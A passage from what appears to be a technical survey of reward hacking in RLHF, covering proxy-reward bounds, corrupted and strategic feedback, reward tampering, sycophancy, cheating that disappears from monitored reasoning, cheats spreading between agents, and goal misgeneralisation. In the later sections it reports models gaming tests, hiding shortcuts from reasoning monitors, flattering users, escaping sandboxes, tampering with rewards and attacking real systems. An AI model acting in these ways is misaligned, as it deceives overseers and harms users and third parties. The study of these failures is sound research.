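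Each answer to a comparison supplies at most one bit. InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings, of at most nine responses each, could supply at most about 610,000 bits. But a reward model built on a language model also contains information from the language model's training text, and it is hard to say how many bits a real task needs.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) assume only that the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated (r > 0) across the states and actions that a base policy visits. The proxy can be arbitrarily wrong elsewhere. In one of their simulations, average speed was a good proxy for short commutes under normal driving. When they optimised average speed, the self-driving cars blocked motorway on-ramps, which let the traffic already on the motorway move faster while the cars behind them waited indefinitely.

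Let G̃ be a policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, and G its gain in true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. If the policy visits nothing that the base policy never visits, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

G ≥ ( G̃ − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ) / r

χ² is the coverage coefficient C(π) − 1 from earlier, based on how often each policy visits each state and action. The proof splits the standardised proxy into r times the true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder with standard deviation √(1 − r²). The average of any quantity with standard deviation 1 can shift by at most √χ² between the two policies, which limits the remainder's contribution.

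For r = 0.8, G̃ = 1 and χ² = 1.25, the true reward rises by at least 0.41 standard deviations. If χ² is 4 and the other values stay the same, the lower bound is −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the base policy.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, find the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation. This gives a tighter bound:

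G ≥ r · G̃ − √(1 − r²) · √( χ² − G̃² )

In the example with χ² = 1.25, the tighter bound guarantees a gain of 0.5 instead of 0.41. Both bounds are positive exactly when G̃² > (1 − r²)χ², so the tighter one certifies no additional policies as improvements. But it is a better objective for the learner, and policies trained on it had higher worst-case rewards in experiments.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in five environments. These are the median true rewards, where higher is better:

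| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

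Penalising visits helped most with insulin, where slightly smaller doses at each step eventually led to dangerous glucose levels. For a chatbot that gives a single response, actions and visits are the same thing, and the advantage of χ² was within the variation between runs. For each method, the table uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A developer who can't observe the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way and also estimate r.

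### What each remedy assumes about the error

| Remedy | What has to be true of the error |
|---|---|
| Early stopping or a KL limit | It is light-tailed, and small near the reference policy |
| χ² or Rényi limit | It may have heavier tails, but must still be moderate under the reference policy |
| Ensemble of reward models | Different reward models make different errors |
| Fresh labels | People notice the error when they see the new responses |

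A limit on χ² handles the heavy-tailed example much better than a KL limit. Moving the extreme outputs from probability 10⁻¹² to 0.001 gives a χ² of about a million but a KL divergence of only 0.02. If χ² were limited to 1, the probability of the extreme outputs could rise only to about one in a million, and the average gain from them would be about 2. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem still wouldn't apply, because an error with this tail has infinite variance.

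Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, bound the gain in proxy reward using Rényi divergences, a family that includes log C(π). They assume that the probability of a reward more than t from the average falls at least as fast as exp(−(t/s)^θ), for some scale s. A smaller θ allows heavier tails, and θ below 1 covers heavy-tailed cases. They prove that, at a fixed Rényi divergence D, the gain in proxy reward is at most of order (D + c)^(1/θ), where c is a constant. This rules out unlimited proxy gains but doesn't show that the true reward improves. The theorem also doesn't cover a tail of t⁻², which falls too slowly to meet the assumption.

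Best-of-n is limited because it makes no response more than n times as likely. With the t⁻² error and n = 1,000, the error of the selected response averages about 54 above normal, compared with at least 1,000 for the policy at a KL divergence of 0.02. An excess error of 54 could still easily outweigh any difference in quality.

An ensemble combines several reward models by averaging their scores or taking the lowest. If five models have independent errors with standard deviation 1, the error of their average has standard deviation 0.45. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, that figure is 0.77, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.71. Models fitted to the same comparisons will usually share some errors. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that ensembles reduce overoptimisation, including a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and others. That paper also found that ensembles don't eliminate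 it.

Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model trained on fresh labels, adds βd log k to the final true reward. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, so it can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds.

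## Corrupted, strategic and manipulated feedback

Fresh labels improve a reward model only if people answer honestly. The earlier sections assumed that they do, even when they are biased or see only part of what happened. But an attacker can alter stored answers, annotators can misreport what they want to steer the result, and a trained system can change the feedback through its own actions.

### Corrupted labels

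Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give an attacker a corruption budget ε. The attacker inspects a finished dataset of N comparisons and may rewrite up to εN of them, including the answers and the trajectories. Most of the resulting regret bounds have the form

g(ε) + c/√N

More data shrink only the second term.

Suppose people prefer response A to response B 55% of the time, which under Bradley–Terry means that A's reward is higher by 0.20. An attacker who can rewrite 5% of the comparisons can make the split 50–50 by turning some of A's wins into losses. If B's reward were higher by 0.20, the attacker could produce the same even split by rewriting 5% in B's disfavor. The learner can't distinguish the two cases, so in at least one of them its choice falls short of the better response by at least 0.10 in reward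 on average, however much data it has. An attacker who can rewrite 6% could make the worse response look better.

Random errors do much less harm. If 5% of the answers flipped at random, A would still win 54.5% of the time, and enough data would show that it is better. An attacker can also concentrate on rare comparisons. If only 2% of the dataset compares A with B, a budget of 5% is enough to rewrite all of that evidence. The size of g(ε) therefore depends on coverage:

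| What the data must cover | Order of g(ε) | ε = 1% | ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every direction in feature space | Nearly ε | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| The target policy, with an extra condition on its average features | √ε | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| The target policy | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.1 |

These figures leave out large factors. The √ε bound also contains H²d^(3/2), which is about 3,200 for 10 steps and 10 features. If the remaining constants are 1, the bound is informative only when the attacker controls less than about 0.04% of the data.

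Mandal and colleagues fit the reward by trimmed maximum likelihood, which looks for the reward and the 1 − ε share of comparisons that fit each other best. The algorithm alternates between fitting a reward and dropping the comparisons that are least probable under that reward. When coverage is incomplete, it then chooses a policy pessimistically, with a confidence set wide enough to allow for the corruption. Trimming works against answers that contradict a strong pattern, such as votes against a response that nearly everyone prefers. It can't help in the example with A and B, where the altered answers look like ordinary disagreement.

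A learner that keeps asking people needs a budget for the whole process. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* considers M sources that all answer in each of K rounds. Each source's answer probabilities may differ from the ideal ones by at most ω in total. If the learner knows the transition probabilities, its regret is of order

√(K/M) + ω

up to logarithms and the number of features. A lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid either term.

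With a million rounds and four sources, if every source is off by 5 percentage points in every round, ω is 50,000 and √(K/M) is 500. Using 400 sources would reduce √(K/M) to 50 but leave ω unchanged. The lower bound comes from a case much like A and B. One action beats a reference 55% of the time and another beats it 50% of the time, but every source answers as if both were at 50%. A learner that can't tell which action is better picks the worse one half the time on average, for a regret of 0.05 × 500,000 = 25,000. Regret per round can therefore go to zero only if the average deviation does too.

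A learner that treats every answer as honest can have regret of order ω√K. For ω = 100 and the same four sources, that is 100,000 instead of 600, ignoring constants. The proposed algorithm gives less weight to comparisons about which it was very uncertain when it made them, because a few misleading answers to those could change its estimate a lot. The algorithm needs an upper limit on ω in advance, and the guarantee does not hold if the true value is higher.

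### Annotators who steer the result

An annotator who misreports has a goal, so a developer can try to remove the incentive. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study a learner that fits a reward for each annotator and maximises the average. In their simplest example there are two annotators and two features. Suppose the first annotator cares only about brevity and the second only about politeness:

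| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Politeness | 0.5 | 0 |
| First annotator's true reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second annotator's true reward | 0.5 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 0.75 |
| First annotator's claimed reward | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the false claim | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If both annotators are honest, the learner picks a. If the first answers as if politeness were as bad as brevity is good, the learner picks b, which raises the first annotator's reward from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the second's from 0.5 to 0. In comparisons of a with b, the first annotator only has to exaggerate a real preference for b. Honest answers would favour b 56% of the time, and the false ones favour it 68%.

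One annotator among many can also cause serious losses. Suppose ten annotators each gain 0.1 from response a and nothing from b, while an eleventh gains nothing from a and 0.01 from b. The eleventh claims a reward of nearly 1 for b by pretending to value a feature that nobody cares about. The learner switches to b, and the true total falls from about 1 to 0.01. There is a limit to this, because the learner caps the size of each annotator's weights. If the other ten had each gained 1 from a, the false claim would have changed nothing. The largest possible loss in average reward therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of annotators. (The paper states a larger loss, because its proof adds up rewards that its definition averages.)

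A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k annotators, any strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average reward, even with unlimited data. Their proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof voting rule with three or more possible outcomes must always follow the same voter.

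Suppose ten annotators each have a different favourite, worth 1 to that person and almost nothing to the others, but all have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each of them. A method that always follows one annotator, even one chosen at random, gives the ten an average value of about 0.1, while the shared second choice would give them 0.99.

The proposed algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, avoids this result by making an additional assumption. It fits a separate reward for each annotator, takes the median of the annotators' weights on each feature, and then chooses a policy pessimistically. Suppose five annotators give a feature weights of −0.4, −0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The average is −0.02 and the median is −0.1. If the last annotator claims a weight of 1 instead, the median doesn't change, but the average rises to 0.08, and a learner that uses the average would try to increase the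 feature rather than decrease it.

The additional assumption is that a policy can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. Each feature then becomes a separate choice between more and less, and the voting theorem doesn't apply to choices between two outcomes. This assumption rules out most real trade-offs, including the one between brevity and politeness in the table.

Under it, an annotator can gain at most on the order of κ√(d/n) by misreporting, where n is the number of comparisons per annotator and κ measures how well that annotator's data cover every policy. The data must cover more than the best policy because a false report could lead the learner to any policy.

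If everyone is honest, the stated bound on regret is of order √(d/k) plus k√(d/n) times a coverage factor for the best policy, where d is the number of features, k is the number of annotators and n is the number of comparisons from each annotator. With 10 features, 100 annotators and a coverage factor of 1, reducing the second term to 0.1 requires ten million comparisons from each annotator, ignoring constants.

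The first term is meant to cover the gap between the median and the average. The proof assumes this gap vanishes as the number of annotators grows, which is true if their weights are spread symmetrically but not in general. If 60% of annotators give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it a weight of 1, the average is 0.34. The median approaches −0.1 as the number of annotators grows, so the algorithm would minimise a feature that raises average reward. The median resists exaggeration because extreme weights have little effect on it, whether they are exaggerated or sincere.

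### Systems that influence their own feedback

These results assume that the system in training doesn't change how people answer. In Mandal and colleagues' setting, the attacker alters a dataset that exists before the policy is trained. The bounds for several sources assume that the ideal answer probability depends only on the two trajectories shown, and that the limit ω holds whatever policies the learner runs. Even the evaluators in an earlier section who saw only a log file answered any given pair of logs in a fixed way.

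A system that can pressure evaluators or change the record of their answers breaks this assumption, because the answer for a given pair can then depend on what the system has done. If the system can do this in every round, ω may be proportional to K, in which case the bound gives no information.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models the problem by giving each state a true reward and an observed reward. A corruption function, which can differ from state to state, turns the true reward into the observed one. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower makes its sensor report the maximum reward.

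"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that if any true reward function and any corruption are possible, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as the worst policy's. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world in which a true reward of R becomes 1 − R and the corruption changes so that the observations stay the same. A policy therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and its total true rewards in the two worlds add up to the number of steps.

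Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. If it spends 70 of 100 steps in the shower and the rest in the kitchen, its regret is 30 if the observations are right and 70 if the true rewards are reversed. Splitting its time evenly gives a regret of 50 in both cases, and no policy can guarantee a lower regret.

Limiting the number of corrupt states doesn't solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues consider a Bayesian agent that knows that at most two states are corrupt and tries to maximise the true reward. Good states are common, and the agent can stay in any state. Rewards lie between 0.01 and 1, but with 100 states that might be corrupt, the agent can still lose 0.99 per step in the long run, the largest possible loss. It settles in the state it estimates to be best, but its only direct evidence about that state's reward comes from the state itself.

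### Feedback from somewhere else

The learner can recover the true reward if it can get feedback about one state while it is in another. Feedback about the shower, for example, is reliable if the robot receives it in a state known to be safe. If at most q states are corrupt, the robot can also collect feedback about the shower in more than 2q different states and take the majority answer, which is correct because uncorrupted reports outnumber corrupt ones. Three states are therefore enough when at most one is corrupt.

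Everitt and colleagues prove that if every state meets one of these conditions and the system can always get from any state to any other, it can learn the true reward in finite expected time. The Bayesian agent's regret per step then goes to zero. Their upper bound on the learning time is very large because the proof has the system move at random. The bound is about 4 × 10¹⁹ steps for 100 states, 4 actions and an expected travel time of at most 10 steps between states.

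An ordinary reinforcement learner observes each state's reward only in that state, so it meets these conditions only if the relevant states are known to be safe. Learning from a person's actions can also fail. In one of the paper's examples, the system misperceives what the person does in a particular state and has no other evidence about whether the person likes that state.

The theorem also requires corruption to depend on where the system is, not on what people are judging. This assumption fits a faulty sensor better than a persuasive output. If an output misleads everyone who sees it, 21 evaluators in different places will all judge it wrongly.

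Randomness offers some protection when there is no outside feedback. A quantilising agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of going to the one with the highest. Suppose one of 1,000 states is corrupt and the threshold is 0.97. Everitt and colleagues assume that good states are plentiful, which here means at least 32 states qualify. The agent then picks the corrupt state at most about 3% of the time, and its regret per step is at most 0.06. If 10% of the states are corrupt, the bound rises to 0.53.

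### Incentives to interfere with the reward

Everitt and colleagues' theorems concern what a learner can find out, while *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, 2022) considers what a capable agent would try to do. In its example, a box displays a number that measures how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's past experience is consistent with its reward being either the number on the box or whatever the camera reads. If the agent tests both hypotheses and finds that its reward is the camera's reading, it can get the most reward by controlling that reading.

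This is an argument from assumptions about the agent, not a theorem about a particular algorithm. It assumes that the agent thinks of both hypotheses, plans rationally under uncertainty, and has no strong bias towards the intended one. It also assumes that the agent loses little by testing them and that people can't stop it from interfering.

Whether the agent runs the test depends on the probability it gives the camera hypothesis and on how far ahead it plans. Suppose the test loses 1 unit of reward and control of the camera would add 1,000. An agent that gives the camera hypothesis a probability of only 1% expects to gain 10 from the test, so it goes ahead. It would not run the test if the probability were below 0.1%. Nor would it at 1% if it planned only a short way ahead and control was therefore worth 50, since the expected gain would be 0.5. If the agent plans far ahead, its bias towards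 the intended hypothesis must therefore be very strong to prevent the test.

Alex Turner questioned this view of the agent in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour led to reward, and that the resulting policy need not represent reward or plan to get more of it. If a system never interferes with its reward during training, training cannot strengthen that behaviour. This argument is weaker for a system that plans by predicting its reward, which is the kind Cohen and colleagues describe. It also does not establish which kind of system a given training process will produce. The experiment on broken promises described earlier is some evidence that training can move a model towards seeking reward.

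Developers could also build agents that don't fit the argument's assumptions. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, for example, judges each plan by the worst world-model it still considers plausible. If one of the plausible models is the intended one, in which the number on the box is what counts, controlling the camera has little value in the worst case, so the agent has no reason to prefer it to improving the world. This protection depends on the agent's prior giving the intended model enough weight for it to remain plausible.

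## Observed failures compared with what the theorems assume

The theory does exclude one common failure, fitting a reward model to too few comparisons. Gao and colleagues' reward models failed this way with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Suppose a developer cares about 1,000 pairs of responses, and people independently pick the better response in each pair 60% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority of n answers is wrong with probability at most e^(−0.02n), so about 500 answers per pair are enough to get all 1,000 majorities right with 95% probability. If the fitted reward still ranks one of these pairs wrongly, the cause is probably a false assumption, and collecting more answers of the same kind won't help.

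### Sycophancy

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes combined to weaken its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations before launch tracked sycophancy.

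Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a reward model makes a policy agree more often with a user's false belief. Let p be the probability that the reference policy agrees. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r̂/β) over its agreeing responses, m₀ the average over its correcting responses, and Z the average over all of them. For the best policy under a KL penalty,

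change in the probability of agreeing = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

This follows from the formula for that policy in the first section. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If the KL penalty is strong, whether agreement increases or decreases depends only on whether agreeing responses have a higher average reward than corrections.

That average gap is linear in the reward, so when a developer takes a weighted sum of several reward signals, their gaps combine with the same weights. Suppose the primary signal favours corrections by 0.5 and users' ratings favour agreement by 0.8. With weights of 80% and 20%, the total favours corrections by 0.24. With equal weights, it favours agreement by 0.15. Such a shift would fit OpenAI's account, although the company calls it an early assessment and doesn't separate the effects of the different changes.

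Shapira and colleagues trace the gap back to the comparisons. If people follow Bradley–Terry and the data are unlimited, the average gap equals the average log-odds that people prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one. Suppose the reference policy gives ten equally common agreeing responses and one correction. People prefer nine of the agreeing responses to the correction 60% of the time, and the tenth, which is crude flattery, only 1% of the time. The gap is

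0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09

so the reward model favours the correction on average. But training makes agreement rarer only if β is above about 10. With a weaker penalty, the nine more attractive responses dominate the average of e^(r̂/β). If the reference policy agrees 20% of the time, the trained policy agrees 25% of the time at β = 1 and 93% at β = 0.1.

To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. They had a model write 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the endorsements had the higher average score. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. These results support the predicted direction of the effect, but the 30% to 40% figure is a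 less certain guide to ordinary use because the model was instructed to agree or to correct.

This is consistent with the theorems about learning from comparisons, which take the reward behind people's answers as the true one. If people favour agreement, a sycophantic policy can therefore have low regret. More ratings would only have measured users' taste for agreement more precisely. The trial with users had the same weakness, since it also measured whether they liked the responses. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which would change what the data measure.

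One theorem does rule out an increase in sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every response that endorses a false belief, where

λ = max{ 0, β log(m₁/m₀) }

In the example, λ is 0.30 at β = 1 and 0.39 at β = 0.1. In both cases the trained policy agrees exactly 20% of the time, the same as the reference policy. This policy is the closest in KL divergence to what ordinary RLHF would produce, among all policies that don't increase agreement. The developer needs to know which prompts contain a false belief and which responses endorse it. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector makes mistakes that training could exploit.

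### A penalty on what a model writes

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces Google's safety work on the model. Its developers also studied a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of cheats that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

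If the number of cheats also rose by 26%, then for every 100 cheats at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent cheats would have risen from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement.

A simple example reproduces the incentive. Suppose a shortcut always gets a reward of 1, an honest attempt gets 1 half the time, and mentioning the shortcut subtracts 2. An honest attempt averages 0.5, an open shortcut scores −1, and a silent shortcut scores 1. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers only the score of the open shortcut, so a guarantee that training finds the highest-scoring policy would still guarantee the failure. The developer cared about whether the model cheated, but the penalty depended on whether it mentioned cheating. This violates the assumption that the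 score depends on what the developer cares about. The result resembles deceptive inflation, with a detector that reads only the reasoning in place of a human evaluator.

Penalising the shortcut itself removes the incentive, even with a poor detector. If the detector finds a share q of all shortcuts, whether or not the model mentions them, a penalty of 2 reduces the average value of a shortcut to 1 − 2q. Honest attempts are better once q exceeds 25%. Li and colleagues' theorem about monitors follows the same logic, but it requires a verifier that can recognise a shortcut from what the model did.

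A comparable run supports the explanation, because after its developers made the model's thoughts no longer visible, the model mentioned cheating about equally often throughout training. This evidence still comes from two small runs. The mistake is not unusual. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a fraction of the company's runs had also trained on written reasoning by accident.

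### Agents that copy each other

A policy can also start to cheat without any change to its weights. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code that suited the test, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Working alone, agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could read what its teammates had submitted in the previous round. When this record contained a cheat labelled "accepted", 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

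Rejecting the cheat offered limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated. A sentence in the instructions could also matter. When Vaid told single agents that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen anyone else do so.

In the theory of a single learner, the record is part of a prompt drawn from a fixed distribution. Here the agents write part of each other's prompts, so the distribution depends on how they behave. Suppose each agent sees one random teammate's work, and cheats 94% of the time after seeing a cheat and 4% of the time otherwise. If a share c of the agents cheat in one round, the share in the next round is 0.04 + 0.9c. Starting from 4%, the share rises to 40% over repeated rounds. If each agent sees three teammates' work and one cheat among them has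 the same effect, the share rises to 94%. Tests of agents that saw only honest work would show a 4% cheating rate in both cases.

The earlier bound on average regret under changing prompts still applies. But if one training prompt in 10,000 had an accepted cheat and half of the prompts after deployment do, the bound grows by a factor of at least 5,000. Theorems about several learners don't help much either. Wang and colleagues' self-play method finds an equilibrium of the game that its rewards define, and in Vaid's experiments the system accepted only code that passed the faulty test. If passing that test were the reward, an equilibrium would be for every learner to cheat.

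Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, where the record had no labels, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds on one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test, so the results don't show how often cheating spreads in ordinary work.

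### Goals that differ from the reward

Many of the theorems concern a policy that maximises some score, whereas training produces a neural network that did well on the training inputs. Langosco et al. (2022) and Shah et al. (2022) gave examples of what they called goal misgeneralisation, in which a network keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. During training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" produce almost the same behaviour. Let α be the share of training mazes in which the two goals conflict, and let returns lie between 0 and 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner then has an average return at most α below that of the best policy.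 A guarantee that training ends within ε of the best policy therefore allows this mouse if α is no larger than ε.

With α = 0.01, the loss in training is at most 0.01. If the cheese is somewhere else in 90% of the mazes after deployment, and the mouse gets nothing in those, it loses 0.9. The reward was correct in every maze, and the training distribution included some of the mazes where the mouse fails. The theorem shows that such a policy is possible. Whether training finds it depends on which behaviour the network learns more easily, and the theorem doesn't model that.

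Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a different training objective excludes the failure. The objective is to minimise the largest regret that an adversary can cause by choosing the mazes, rather than to maximise the average return. A policy that sees the whole maze can in principle be optimal in every one, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has regret of at most ε in every maze, and therefore on any mixture of mazes. In their grid-world experiments, training methods based on this idea misgeneralised less than standard training, but didn't always find a policy with low worst-case regret.

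The theorem assumes that the developer can train in the mazes where the goals conflict, and that the reward is correct there. Reward hacking violates the second assumption. "Do the task" and "get a high score" lead to the same behaviour unless the training environment lets the system cheat, in which case the reward wrongly favours the high score. An adversary that looked for high regret under that reward would train the system in environments where it can cheat, and teach it to do so.

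Anthropic researchers trained a large model on 80 real training environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems, tampered with its own reward function, and gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of the company's public models did anything as severe. In tests without a clear grader or a rewarded way to misbehave, the trained model appeared aligned. This suggests that it had learned to pursue scores in general, not just to repeat the tricks that had worked in training.

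In an earlier and milder case of the same failure, Claude Mythos Preview began to write notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, a habit it had picked up in environments that did mention one. Anthropic undid three days of the model's training in February 2026 as a result.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a link between reward hacking and broader misalignment. Evidence from outside the company is less clear about how far one leads to the other. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, studied the question in models they have made public, but acknowledge that low rates of misalignment and wide error bars make some of their results hard to interpret.

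Hackable rewards also don't explain every failure. Anthropic examined four incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but the evaluation partner's environment was connected by mistake. One model uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic found that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. This reasoning also appeared in training but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the rewards did not directly encourage it.

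### What still holds on covered inputs

A defender of the theory can reply that a network's learned goal doesn't matter as long as the network behaves well on the inputs people will give it. This is correct for inputs the evidence covers. If a developer tests the finished network on 3,000 random inputs and finds no failures, the failure rate on inputs drawn the same way is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. If no input is more than ten times as common in deployment as in testing, the failure rate in deployment is below 1% with the same confidence. Neither figure depends on how training works or on the network's learned goal.

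The three-term identity for regret also applies to a real network, and a developer can use it to compare the network with the reference policy instead of the unknown best policy. If the network's average learned reward is at least as high as the reference policy's, its true reward can be lower by at most the amount the reward model overestimates the network's reward plus the amount it underestimates the reference policy's. This bound does not require perfect optimisation.

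The reply fails when the tests include nothing like the inputs that arrive after deployment. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never run a test in which a security exercise gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. The reply also fails if a network can tell when it is being tested, since its behaviour in tests is then weak evidence of its behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI found that some of its models reasoned more about how people oversee or grade them as reinforcement learning progressed. This reasoning is not harmful by itself, but a model needs it to get around monitoring.

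Developers seem to be making progress without such guarantees. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The lower rate is useful evidence about similar tasks, but proving a bound on the rate for other tasks would require the assumptions in the table.

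| Failure | Violated assumption | Strongest applicable guarantee | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reward from too few comparisons | None; the sample is too small | Enough comparisons make the error small on covered inputs | Whether people's answers are right on average |
| Sycophancy | People's answers reflect what is good for users | With Shapira and colleagues' penalty, training does not increase agreement with false beliefs | A reliable way to detect false beliefs and agreement with them |
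| Silent shortcuts | The penalty depends on the shortcut itself | With a large enough penalty and an accurate verifier, deception does not pay | A verifier that recognises shortcuts from actions alone |
| Cheating that spreads between agents | Prompts come from a fixed distribution | Average regret grows at most by the largest factor by which any prompt becomes more common | How often agents will see accepted cheats |
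| Goal misgeneralisation | Training inputs clearly separate the intended goal from others | Low worst-case regret over all training environments carries over to any mixture of them | Environments where the goals conflict, with correct rewards |
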